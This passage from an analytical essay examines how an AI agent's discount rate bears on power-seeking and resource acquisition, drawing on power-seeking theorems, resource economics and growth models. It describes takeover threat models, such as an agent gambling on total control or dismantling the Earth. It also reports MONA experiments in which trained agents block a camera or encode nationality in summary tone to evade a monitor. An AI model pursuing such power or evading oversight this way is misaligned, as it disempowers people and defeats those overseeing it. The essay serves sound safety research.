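| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.9986 |

For a given return, a near resource attracts agents across a wider range of discount factors than a distant one. A detour of T years that multiplies an agent's earnings by m is worthwhile only if the agent's annual discount rate, δ, is less than ln(m)/T. A much richer resource can make up for the distance, but raising m from 2 to a million makes the highest acceptable discount rate only 20 times larger. A 10,000-year detour that multiplied earnings by a million would not be worthwhile at a discount rate above 0.14% a year.

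Suppose the agent must choose between a 1-step detour that doubles its earnings and a 100-step detour that multiplies them by 100. It takes neither if γ is below 0.5, the near resource if γ is between 0.5 and about 0.961, and the distant one if γ is higher. It switches to the distant resource only because it can't have both. If it could, a patient agent would have no reason to leave the near resource alone, since its γ would be above the 0.5 needed to make that resource worth taking.

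If the task is limited, with T steps left and no discounting, a detour that takes k steps and multiplies output by m is worthwhile when m(T − k) is greater than T. An agent with 1,000 steps left would spend up to 500 of them on doubling its output, but it would ignore any detour that took longer than the remaining time, however much it would raise output.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled resource-seeking more directly. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes their model as a world of separate regions in which an agent allocates resources at each step to generate new resources at the next. If the agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, it strips that region whenever doing so yields more usable resources than it uses up. It does this even without hostility to whoever lives there, and however rich the other regions are, because the surplus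 is still worth having.

The model assumes that the resources from stripping a region arrive one step later, which makes this conclusion easier to reach. Under that assumption, a region that returns twice the resources used to strip it is worth stripping at any γ above 0.5. If the return took 100 steps to arrive, γ would have to exceed 0.993. The agent also needs enough time left to use the surplus. The model therefore fits a distant star much less well than a nearby planet that a fast-growing industry could exploit within a few years.

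### Shortening the horizon on purpose

If patience makes agents seek control, designers might prevent this by training agents to be short-sighted. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of this idea by giving an agent an optimisation horizon of one step, equivalent to γ = 0, so an action earns no credit for the rewards it makes possible later. To keep the agent useful on long tasks, an overseer gives it extra reward for actions that look likely to help later. The agent can then learn long plans, but training favours only those whose steps make sense to the overseer.

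One experiment uses a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole, and the game ends when the camera detects that a box has gone in. The agent gains 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. It can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. For an agent that doesn't discount, the second box is worth up to 100 extra steps. Farquhar and colleagues found that the agent with a one-step horizon didn't learn to block the camera, and that blocking became more likely as they lengthened the horizon.

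In another experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more harshly when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. This evaded a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality, and the model scored higher than it could have without the hidden information. The model with the one-step horizon scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

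In both tricks, the system gains a little control through an early action that helps it only through a later one. The experiments are good evidence that the training horizon affects whether a system learns to do this. They are weaker evidence about resource-seeking in general, since the worlds were tiny and two of the three experiments lasted only two steps.

Farquhar and colleagues note that the method doesn't prevent harm that takes only one step, so designers have to keep each step small enough for an overseer to judge. Even an agent that ignored future rewards could seize a power station if it could do so in a single step. The method also fails if the overseer's approval depends on real results. When the researchers based approval on how well a frozen copy of the model finished the task, the model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. Removing a training incentive also doesn't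 rule out long-term goals from some other source.

Shorter horizons also generally produce less powerful systems, according to Farquhar and colleagues, who don't recommend their method for today's models. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to lengthen horizons, which makes short horizons a doubtful safeguard against resource-seeking in practice.

### From options to catastrophe

Thorstad accepts the mathematics of the theorems but argues that they don't support the conclusions people draw from them. To show that power-seeking AI threatens humanity, one has to establish what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. An agent could resist being switched off without wanting nearly that much power. It could even seek power, in Turner and colleagues' sense, to save the whales.

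Thorstad also objects to counting shuffled rewards. If someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but this doesn't mean that the person only narrowly avoided becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder creates many more shuffles that favour crime, without making crime any more likely. This objection seems right, and Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it by noting that designers usually try to specify good reward functions. Without knowing something about how training selects a system's goals, we can infer little from the theorems about how likely the trained system is to seek power.

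Thorstad's Dreamland problem uses the theorems' own results to challenge them. It replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. With 100 Dreamland states and independent rewards, a very patient agent in the running example would choose Dreamland at least 96% of the time.

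This leaves defenders of the theorems with two unappealing replies. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case designers could make AIs safe by telling them about it. Or they could say that a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. But then the number of states doesn't matter, and shutdown being only one state is no longer a reason to expect agents to avoid it.

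The second reply is more plausible. An agent that wants paperclips gets nothing from any state in Dreamland, so adding more states there doesn't attract it. It wants iron because more iron means more paperclips, however anyone counts the states. The detour calculation relies on that kind of gain, so Dreamland doesn't undermine it as an argument for resource-seeking. But the calculation assumes a goal that more matter would serve, and it can't show that most AIs will have such a goal.

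The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has also studied which goals are instrumentally convergent. According to Thorstad, Gallow agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open but doubts that this would lead them to disempower humans, since doing so could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. As an example of how keeping options open can protect things, Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, because it can't get the unbroken vase back.

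As with the vase, an agent that wants to keep its options open has a reason not to dismantle the Earth if it couldn't rebuild it, but no reason to leave the planet in human hands. Controlling the Earth would let the agent decide later what to do with it, so for such an agent the theorems support taking the Earth more than using it up. This restraint may not last if the agent has a definite goal that the Earth's matter would serve.

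### How soon the power arrives

Tarsney tries to preserve what is true in the idea without relying on discounted rewards. In this framework, agents choose between branches of a decision tree and care only about the final outcome. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one branch offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the branch that offers more. If that branch improves the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

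Tarsney discusses Gallow's complaint that results like these become trivial if "power" simply means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up. The results are simple, but they usefully imply that an agent may accept some risk to gain power. The greater problem is that real choices usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can settle all of them. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the others equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first branch, while one that wants only a single outcome prefers the second. We can't say which branch offers more power without knowing more about the agent's goals.

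The prediction that agents will seek power is firmer when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most of Tarsney's agents would want this unless pursuing it had very large downsides or their prospects were already excellent. Tarsney expects the argument to be much less informative in a world with many powerful agents, where a bid for power is risky and even the strongest agent can't realistically expect total control.

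Time doesn't appear explicitly in this framework, but it affects how much power is worth. Suppose an agent gets half the maximum possible reward every year. It can bid for total control, which would give it the maximum reward once it succeeded. If the bid fails, people shut it down immediately. If V is the share of total value that comes after the moment of success, the agent should accept any chance of failure below V/(1 + V).

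| Discount rate | Control after 10 years | Control after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7% a year | 33% | 0.09% |
| 1% a year | 48% | 27% |
| 0.1% a year | 50% | 48% |

At a discount rate of 7% a year, the agent would accept a one in three risk of shutdown in exchange for control within a decade, but less than a one in a thousand risk for control that took a century. Impatience makes an agent much less willing to gamble on distant power, but the agent would still take large risks for power it could have soon.

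## What extraction economics says about which deposit goes first and how fast

The detour calculations treated a near resource and a distant one as separate prospects, each worth pursuing below some discount rate. An agent that expects to get both must also decide which to take first and how quickly to use it up. Mine owners face much the same decision, and most economic work on it goes back to a 1931 paper by Harold Hotelling.

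### Hotelling's rule

Suppose a tonne of ore sells for $60 and costs $20 to extract, so its net price (the sale price minus the extraction cost) is $40. If the owner sells it now and invests the $40 at 5% interest, they will have $42 in a year. Leaving the ore in the ground and selling it next year is more profitable only if its net price will be above $42 by then.

If owners expect less than $42, they all sell now. This pushes down today's price and leaves less ore for next year, which pushes up next year's price. If they expect more than $42, they all hold back and prices move the other way. The market settles only when owners don't mind whether they sell now or later, so the net price has to rise at the rate of interest. With n₀ for today's net price and r for the interest rate,

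n(t) = n₀ × e^(rt).

Livernois (2009), in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*, describes this rule as the theoretical core of the economics of nonrenewable resources.

A higher interest rate brings extraction forward. Suppose that extraction costs nothing and that buyers spend the same total on ore every year, so they buy half as much when the price doubles. Since the price rises at the interest rate, r, sales fall at the same rate. For total sales to equal the whole deposit, owners must always sell at a yearly rate of r times the ore that is left. Half of the ore is gone after 10 years at an interest rate of 7%, after 69 years at 1%, and after 693 years at 0.1%.

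### An owner with no customers

An AI that consumed what it extracted would have no buyers and no market price, and it might have nowhere to earn interest. Hotelling's reasoning still works if we replace the interest rate with the agent's discount rate δ and the net price with the value the agent gets from using one more unit. The first substitution holds at least if the agent can't reinvest what it extracts. The agent's plan is best when it can't gain by moving a unit from one year to another, which means that an extra unit has the same discounted value in every year.

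The best extraction speed then depends on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If an extra unit is worth q^(−η) in a year when the agent uses q units, the agent should use up the remaining deposit at a yearly rate of δ/η. The table shows how long the first half of the deposit lasts.

| Discount rate | η = 1 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% a year | 10 years | 1 year | 5 weeks |
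| 1% a year | 69 years | 7 years | 8 months |
| 0.1% a year | 693 years | 69 years | 7 years |
| 0.001% a year | 69,000 years | 6,900 years | 690 years |

The column for η = 1 matches the market example. An agent that values its billionth paperclip as much as its first has an η of zero. At any positive discount rate, even 0.001%, it would want to use up the deposit as fast as its equipment allowed. At a rate of zero, it would be indifferent between all schedules that eventually used everything. So a low discount rate alone would not make an agent use up the Earth slowly. The slow depletion in Hotelling's theory also depends on extra ore being worth less when there is more of it.

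In Hotelling's model, a mine owner sells ore as soon as he digs it up, but an agent could store it. Hotelling's calculation would then determine when the agent uses matter, and the agent could take control of that matter much earlier.

### Why the cheapest deposit goes first

When deposits differ in extraction cost, the standard result is that an owner should empty the cheapest before starting the next. Economists usually credit this rule to Orris Herfindahl, who published it in 1967. Sinn (1981) gives a short proof. If an owner planned to extract an expensive unit before a cheap one, swapping their dates would reduce the present value of extraction costs without changing how much ore is sold each year, so the original plan can't have been the best one.

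Suppose a unit costs 1 to extract from a near deposit and 5 from a far one, and the agent wants one unit now and another in T years. Taking the near unit first costs 1 + 5e^(−rT) in present value, and taking the far unit first costs 5 + e^(−rT). Going near first therefore saves

4(1 − e^(−rT)).

| Interest or discount rate | Saving if T = 10 years | Saving if T = 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7% a year | 2.01 | 4.00 |
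| 1% a year | 0.38 | 2.53 |
| 0.1% a year | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The saving comes entirely from delaying the larger cost. An agent with a discount rate of zero faces a total cost of 6 in either order, so cost alone gives it no reason to start with the near deposit. At 0.1% a year and a gap of ten years, starting there saves only 0.04 units. The agent would reverse the order for anything worth more than that, such as learning something from the near deposit while it was still intact.

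This result holds only if the agent eventually wants both units. If it will only ever need one, it takes the near one at every discount rate and saves 4. A patient agent with a modest goal could therefore be more likely than a patient agent that wants everything to use the Earth instead of the asteroids, although it would need much less of the Earth.

The calculation's other limit is that it assumes fixed technology. If better technology cuts all extraction costs by a steady proportion m each year, a unit that costs 5 today costs 5e^(−mT) after T years. The saving becomes 4(1 − e^(−(r+m)T)), so technical progress affects it just as a discount rate does. With costs falling at 5% a year and a gap of ten years, even an agent that discounts nothing saves 1.57 by going near first, because it extracts the far deposit after its technology has improved. An AI early in its development would probably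 expect its technology to improve quickly, so expected progress seems a better reason for a patient agent to start nearby than the cost difference itself.

Uncertainty about when a new technology will arrive can either speed up or slow down an owner's depletion of a deposit (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1981, *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty*). Owners have reason to use the resource before it loses its value if they expect a cheap substitute soon, and to save some if they fear a long wait.

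### Exceptions to the order

*On Two Folk Theorems Concerning the Extraction of Exhaustible Resources* (Kemp and Long, 1980) showed that the cheapest-first rule can fail for a whole economy, which has to supply its own labour and consume its own output. For example, a society might have 10 hours of labour a year for two years and two deposits. The easier deposit holds 10 units and takes 1 hour of labour per unit, while the harder one takes 5 hours per unit. If the society empties the easier deposit first, it consumes 10 units in the first year and 2 in the second. If it takes 5 units from the easier deposit and 1 from the harder one each year, it consumes 6 units in both years.

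The total is 12 either way, so a society that gains less from each extra unit of consumption does better by mixing the deposits. If η is 1, mixing is better unless the second year counts for less than about 46% of the first. The same arithmetic applies if the expensive units come from a substitute that never runs out, so Kemp and Long also rejected the common belief that an economy should exhaust a resource before it starts producing a more expensive substitute.

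According to *Sufficient Conditions for Extracting Least Cost Resource First* (1982), Kemp and Long's exception arises when the resource in the ground is society's only store of wealth. If the society in the example could store ore, it would extract all 10 cheap units in the first year, consume 6 and keep 4. Adding the 2 expensive units extracted in the second year would again give it 6 in both years, and it would come out ahead if the stored units grew in the meantime. An AI could presumably store iron or hydrogen, so it would have little reason to mix deposits to keep consumption steady. If its η is zero, it has no preference for steady consumption anyway.

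Location gives a more relevant exception. Gaudet, Moreaux and Salant (1997) extended Hotelling's theory to deposits and users in different places, with transport costs between them. Suppose iron from the Earth costs 1 to use on the Earth and 8 in the asteroid belt, while iron from the belt costs 5 on the Earth and 2 in the belt. An agent with a factory in each place should supply each factory from the local deposit, at a total cost of 3 rather than 13, so it would use both deposits from the start.

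This saving of 10 is just as large for an agent that doesn't discount the future, because it doesn't come from postponing anything. Which resources count as "nearby" depends on where the agent wants to use them. Earth's gravity makes its iron hard to ship into space, so that iron is better used on Earth, and asteroids are better used for anything built in space. A human-built AI would start with its factories on Earth, but the planet's iron would become less attractive as its industry moved away.

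Gaudet and colleagues also allow for set-up costs, which an owner pays once to open a deposit. Suppose two deposits hold 100 units each. The near one costs 600 to open and 1 per unit, or 700 in total. The far one already has machines in place, so it costs nothing to open and 5 per unit, or 500 in total. An agent that needs only 100 units should use the far deposit, whatever its discount rate. If it will need both deposits and empties each all at once, a positive discount rate also favours starting with the far one, because that postpones the 700 cost.

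Set-up costs probably favour the Earth at first, because people have already built mines, power stations and factories here, while an AI would have to build almost everything in space from scratch. Human resistance would raise the Earth's set-up costs, though much less for an agent that had already taken control.

Owners may also not know how much a deposit holds. Long (2007), in *Extracting Several Resource Deposits of Unknown Size*, considers the best order of extraction when owners can learn a deposit's size by extracting from it. This is less of a problem with planets, whose masses astronomers can measure from a distance.

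### When impatience slows extraction

Farzin (1984) argued in *The Effect of the Discount Rate on Depletion of Exhaustible Resources* that a higher discount rate doesn't always mean faster extraction, contrary to the widely accepted view. This is because the owner has to pay for equipment before any ore comes out. As Stollery (1990) explains in *The discount rate and resource extraction*, a higher rate therefore has two opposing effects. It lowers the value of ore left in the ground, which encourages extraction, but it raises the cost of the capital needed to extract it.

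A small model shows when each effect wins. Suppose a machine costs as much as it produces in k years, never wears out, and is useless once the deposit is empty. The agent values every unit of output equally, whatever the total, and decides at the start how many machines to build. More machines empty the deposit sooner but cost more. If the deposit holds S units and the agent builds enough machines to empty it in T years, it extracts S/T units a year, and the plan is worth

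(S/T) × [(1 − e^(−δT))/δ − k].

The first term in the brackets is the discounted output of a machine that produces one unit a year, and the second is the machine's cost. The value is highest when

(1 + δT) × e^(−δT) = 1 − kδ.

With machines that cost five years of their own output, this gives:

| Discount rate | Years to empty the deposit |
|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 103 |
| 1% a year | 36 |
| 7% a year | 18 |
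| 10% a year | 17 |
| 15% a year | 18 |
| 19% a year | 25 |
| 20% a year or more | the agent never starts |

Raising the annual discount rate to about 10% makes the agent build more machines and finish sooner. Above that, the upfront cost of the machines matters more, and the agent builds fewer. At 20%, even an endless stream of output from a machine is worth only five years' production, which is what the machine costs, so the agent leaves the deposit alone.

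The agent starts only if its discount rate δ is below 1/k, so the limit depends on how quickly the machines repay their cost. A machine that repaid its cost in a month would be worth building at any discount rate below 1,200% a year. Only an agent as impatient as the fast thinker that discounts by subjective time would decline to build it, so ordinary impatience would not protect the Earth from an agent whose machines repaid their cost that quickly.

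At the other end of the table, a very patient agent goes slowly because building fewer machines leaves it with more of what it wants. At a discount rate of 0.0001%, it would take about 3,200 years. This result may not hold if machines can build more machines, which the model leaves out, because the agent would then give up much less to get its equipment.

### How well the rule fits prices and drilling

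Under Hotelling's rule, the net price of a mineral rises at roughly the rate of interest. Most tests have not found this pattern in real markets. One reason is that technical progress, through lower extraction costs and new discoveries, can hold prices down for decades while owners keep extracting.

Another problem is that Hotelling's theory assumes an owner can move any barrel freely from one year to another, so it predicts that owners will pump less whenever they expect prices to rise fast enough. *Hotelling under Pressure* (Anderson, Kellogg and Salant, 2018) found that production from existing wells in Texas does not respond to oil prices, but drilling responds strongly. When prices were 10% higher, drilling was about 6% higher. The data cover 1990 to 2007, according to a summary by PBS.

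Anderson and colleagues' explanation is that pressure in the reservoir limits how fast oil can flow, and this pressure falls as oil comes out. Suppose a well can yield at most 10% of its remaining oil a year. An owner who holds back a barrel today can't sell all of it next year, because the limit still applies. The barrel comes out gradually, after an average delay of ten years. At 5% interest and a constant price, it is worth only two thirds as much as a barrel sold today, so the later price would have to be 50% higher to make holding back worthwhile. Owners therefore run existing wells at full flow almost regardless of the price.

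An oil producer's main choice is when to drill. Anderson and colleagues derive a modified Hotelling's rule that applies to the revenue from drilling a well minus the cost of drilling it. Their model also accounts for the rise, peak and decline of a region's oil production.

This gives some support to the general idea that owners compare acting now with acting later, but it suggests they make that comparison when they open a deposit. An agent dismantling a planet would also face physical limits on its pace, such as its energy supply and the need to get rid of heat. Its discount rate would probably matter most when it decided whether and when to build the equipment. Once the equipment was built, an agent with any use for the output would have little reason to run it below capacity. Texas oil companies are only a rough guide to AIs, but the point about pressure depends on physics, not on anything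 specific to people.

### When an owner profits from extinction

Forests and fish grow back, unlike ore, but a sole owner with a high discount rate may still deplete them. The mathematician Colin Clark showed this in the early 1970s. In a 1973 article quoted in the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007), he wrote that such an owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation". His result contradicted an influential 1962 study of the Pacific halibut fishery, in which James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner concluded that a private owner would never reduce a stock below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, however high the owner's discount rate.

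Suppose someone owns 1,000 whales that would fetch $10,000 each after hunting costs. Killing all of them brings in $10 million, which earns $700,000 a year at 7% interest. If the population can grow by at most 5% a year, keeping it at 1,000 allows a yearly catch of at most 50 whales, worth $500,000. The owner makes more money by killing every whale and investing the proceeds. Onofri and Nunes (2015), in *Microeconomic framework for the economics of whales*, give 4 to 5% a year as the estimated maximum growth rate for blue whales, the species Clark used as an example.

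Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, set out the mathematics. Let x be the population, M the largest population that the habitat can support, and b the rate at which the animals multiply when there are few of them. Without hunting, the population grows by bx(1 − x/M) a year. Leaving one more animal alive raises this yearly growth by b(1 − 2x/M), which is in effect the interest that the animal pays. If hunting costs don't depend on how many animals there are, the owner should let the population settle where this interest equals δ, which gives

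x = (M/2) × (1 − δ/b).

For b = 5%, the owner keeps 50% of the maximum population at a discount rate of zero, 40% at 1%, 20% at 3%, and none at 5% or more. Keeping 50% also gives the largest sustainable catch.

Extinction is the most profitable outcome only if even the last animal is worth more than it costs to catch. Animals often get harder to find as they become rarer, so an owner who leaves more of them alive also saves on hunting. Munro and Sumaila report that Clark had a more rigorous condition, that the discount rate δ must be more than twice the breeding rate b. The saving on hunting costs can at most double the return from leaving an animal alive, so above that rate it can't make preserving the species more profitable. For blue whales, this would mean a discount rate above 8 to 10% a year, still provided that the last whale is worth catching.

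That proviso often fails. *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (Sinn, 1982) shows that if the cost of a catch rises without limit as the stock shrinks, an owner always leaves some animals alive, however slowly they breed. That assumption seems plausible for fish scattered over an ocean, but less so for species that gather in dense schools, such as the Peruvian anchovy, because boats may find the last school almost as easily as the first.

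Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn used data from four fisheries in the Pacific and around Australia to test whether fishing a stock to extinction could be profitable. According to the University of Washington, they found that it never would be, because profits turn negative long before the fish run out. They also found that the most profitable stocks were larger than those that give the largest sustainable catch. With fish that abundant, landing the same or a slightly smaller catch took 20 to 30% less effort.

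Clark and colleagues disputed this. In the fisheries model both sides used, the catch is proportional to E^α × x^β, where E is fishing effort and x is the stock. Clark showed, as Munro and Sumaila recount, that extinction is never optimal if α + β is above 1, but can be optimal at some combination of prices, costs and discount rates if the sum is 1 or less. The sum was exactly 1 in Grafton and colleagues' own model of one of the four fisheries. "Never" therefore seems too strong, although their evidence suggests that rising costs protect many fish even from impatient owners.

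Increasing difficulty of extraction would not protect a planet in the same way. The last tonne of the Earth would be no harder to find than the first, and it would be easier to lift, because gravity weakens as the planet shrinks. If the Earth shrank to half its radius at the same density, moving a tonne from the surface to deep space would take a quarter as much energy as it did at the start. An agent that found it worthwhile to begin dismantling the planet for its matter would therefore have little energy-related reason to stop partway.

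The discount rate matters less when a population can't survive below a certain size. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, proved that extinction can then be the most profitable outcome even at a low discount rate, if the stock starts close enough to that size and catching some animals is still profitable once the stock falls below it. A stock that close to the minimum recovers very slowly. If a population is 10 animals above the minimum and that surplus grows at 5% a year, the surplus takes 92 years to reach 1,000. At a 3% discount rate, a profit 92 years away is worth only 6% as much as the same profit today.

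Cropper also found that a high discount rate doesn't always lead to extinction. If each extra animal caught in a year is worth less than the one before, an owner with a large initial stock may do better by harvesting it indefinitely, even when the discount rate exceeds the rate at which the species can multiply. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser had reached a similar conclusion in 1979 in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*. How an agent uses a living resource thus depends on its patience and on how much of the resource remains when it takes over.

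All of these models concern an owner who wants the animals or their meat. An AI might care only about the sunlight and land that living things use. Solar panels turn a much larger share of sunlight into usable energy than plants do, so an AI that wanted energy could have reason to replace a forest with panels even if it discounted nothing. Patience protects a forest only if its owner wants timber for a long time. Munro and Sumaila note that a manager acting for society can value a species' continued existence for its own sake, and that this can restrain hunting even when the last animal is as cheap to catch as the first. They expect private owners to give that value very little weight. An AI would give it weight only if its goals included it, whatever its discount rate.

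## Why a patient agent takes matter early and may use it late

The models of mines and fisheries treat ore and whales as things to sell or consume. An AI with automated factories could also turn iron into machines that collect more iron, and this greatly changes how its discount rate affects its demand for matter.

### Growth rate against discount rate

Let g be the yearly rate at which the agent's machines multiply when all their output goes into making more machines. A unit of matter used today is worth 1. If the agent invests the unit for T years and then uses the proceeds, it gets e^(gT) units, which are worth

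e^((g−δ)T)

today. Investing is better whenever g is above δ. A stock of machines that doubles every year has a g of about 69%, because e^0.69 is about 2. The table shows what one unit is worth today if the agent invests it at that rate for ten years.

| Discount rate | Value today of 1 unit invested for 10 years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 |
| 10% a year | 377 |
| 50% a year | 6.9 |
| 69% a year | 1 |
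| 100% a year | 0.05 |

The agents that discount at 0% and 10% would both do better to use the unit later than to use it now. The interest rates that *EconEvals* inferred from language models' choices about money are also far below 69%. Only a very impatient agent, such as one with the 220% rate at the top of Ozer and Nti's range, would rather use the unit immediately.

The same comparison applies in year ten, so the agent keeps investing until something stops the growth. An agent that starts with a million tonnes of machinery needs about 52 doublings to reach the mass of the Earth. If all the matter came from the Earth, the agent would take half the planet in the last doubling and 97% in the last five.

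An agent that gains less from each extra unit than from the last would use some of its output while still expanding. In the standard growth model, the best share to reinvest is (1 − δ/g)/η when this is less than 1, where δ is the discount rate, g is the growth rate if everything is reinvested, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. With η at 2 and machines that double every year, the share is 50% at a discount rate of zero and 43% at 10%. With η at 1, it is 86% at a discount rate of 10% and approaches 100% as the rate falls to zero. How quickly extra consumption loses value therefore matters more than how patient the agent is. An agent with an η of zero, which values every extra paperclip equally, reinvests everything for as long as growth lasts.

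### The turnpike

The turnpike theorem is a more general result for economies with many goods, named after the American word for a toll motorway. On a long drive, it is worth going out of your way to reach the motorway and staying on it until you are near your destination, wherever that is. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow applied this idea to economic growth in 1958. If a planner wants as much as possible of some good at a distant date, the best plan is to move quickly to the fastest-growing mix of industries, keep it for most of the time, and switch to the desired good near the end.

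Suppose an agent has 20 years to make as many paperclips as it can. Its machines can either copy themselves, doubling in number every year, or make paperclips at a steady rate. If it switches to paperclips s years before the deadline, its output is proportional to s × e^(−gs), where g is the machines' growth rate, ln 2 per year. Output is highest when s = 1/g, or about 1.44 years. With 100 years instead of 20, the agent would still switch 1.44 years before the end.

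If the agent discounts each paperclip according to when it makes it, the best time to switch is

s = −ln(1 − δ/g)/δ

years before the deadline. That comes to 1.56 years at a discount rate of 10% and 2.6 years at 50%. For more than 17 of the 20 years, an agent that discounts at 50% a year would do exactly what a perfectly patient one does. An agent that wanted mathematical proofs instead of paperclips would also build the same machines for most of the time, if the same machines could make its computers.

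Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, applied the theorem to the US economy in his series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He imagined a planner with fully automated industry and found that it made little difference whether the planner ultimately wanted electricity or shoes. In the first post, machinery rises from 1.1% of output in today's economy to 17.1% in the fastest-growing one, and primary metals rise from 0.6% to 6.7%.

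This is probably a better argument for instrumental convergence than counting shuffled reward functions, because it explains why agents with different goals would want the same goods, and which goods they would want first. But it has conditions:

- The time horizon has to be long. The paperclip maker with only a year left would start on paperclips at once.
- Doubling every input has to double output. This fails if the economy depends on something it can't make more of, such as human workers, or eventually matter itself.
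- The agent's goal has to be something that the fast-growing industries can help produce in large amounts.
- If the agent also values what it uses along the way, its discount rate generally has to be low compared with the growth rate.

An agent that wanted one perfect paperclip would have little use for the turnpike, however patient it was.

### How fast automated industry could grow

All of this depends on g. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates it from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The tables show how much steel, power and machinery it takes to make more steel, power and machinery. From them one can calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself if robots and computers replaced human workers and production methods otherwise stayed as they were in 2017. Binder's estimates for factories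 that run around the clock, with realistic downtime, fall as the series adds complications:

| What the estimate includes | Growth rate g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 85% a year | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 79% a year | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 70% a year | 1.0 years |
| Construction delays | 59% a year | 1.2 years |
| Some consumption by people | 32% a year | 2.2 years |

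According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a doubling time of about a year agrees with other estimates that assume full automation, including one from 2025 by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a single robot could earn 200% of its cost each year and pay for itself in under six months. Binder gets a payback time of six weeks for a $30,000 robot that replaces workers paid $30 an hour. These single-robot figures are less informative than the tables, because more robots are of little use without more factories and power stations.

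Growth is much slower at the start. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts the average doubling time of robot production at about three years. It also estimates that a shortage of high-precision reducers, a kind of gearbox, limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year for now. Today's economy also makes too few of the machines that make other machines. In Binder's model, energy production takes about four years to double after full automation, then about two more to double again.

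Someone who reposted Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) commented that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems fair for economic forecasts, since people might choose to consume more or forbid the factories. The objection matters less for an AI that already controls automated industry and wants as much matter as it can get, because it would have strong reason to grow as fast as it could.

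Better technology could raise g greatly. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a solar power system designed for rapid copying rather than long life, with thin plastic panels that last one year. With 1,000 km power lines and overnight storage, the system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. Binder estimates that, once factories and various delays are included, energy production could double in ten days to a month. Other industries, such as chipmaking, might slow the growth of the whole economy.

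If everything did double every month, g would be about 830% a year, and even an agent with a discount rate of 500% would invest almost everything at first. So as technology improves, agents with higher discount rates begin to behave like patient ones. With g at Binder's 59% a year, an agent would refuse to invest only if its discount rate were above 59%. If a discount rate that high came entirely from hazard, the agent would have to expect a 45% chance of being destroyed within the year.

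### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked through an example of growth on the scale of a planet. Their agent dismantles Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate solar collectors around the Sun. They make these assumptions:

- The machines start with 1 km² of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
- One third of the sunlight that reaches the collectors becomes useful energy.
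- One tenth of that energy goes into throwing material off the planet, which takes about 9 megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into processing the material or is lost.
- Half of the material is suitable for collectors.
- Turning material into collectors and moving them into the right orbit takes five years. They then beam power back to Mercury.

At Mercury's distance from the Sun, each square metre of panel receives about 9 kilowatts, so the starting array has about 3 gigawatts of useful power. The tenth reserved for lifting can launch 33 kg a second, or about 5 million tonnes over five years. Armstrong and Sandberg allow nearly 4 kg of reflector per square metre, so this is enough for about 670 km² of new collectors. These provide power to lift material for still more, and growth settles at roughly 100% a year.

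Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass removed in the last four years. With exponential growth of 100% a year, about 98% of the work happens in the final four years, so after 27 years Mercury would have lost only a few per cent of its mass. Starting with an array a thousand times smaller would delay the end by only about seven years.

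The project would appeal to an agent with almost any discount rate well below 100% a year. At 10%, a result 31 years away keeps only about 4.5% of its value, but by then the agent's power would have grown by many orders of magnitude. Mercury is also an attractive target however patient the agent is, because its gravity is weak and its sunlight is strong. An agent that could get machines to Mercury might well start there instead of on Earth.

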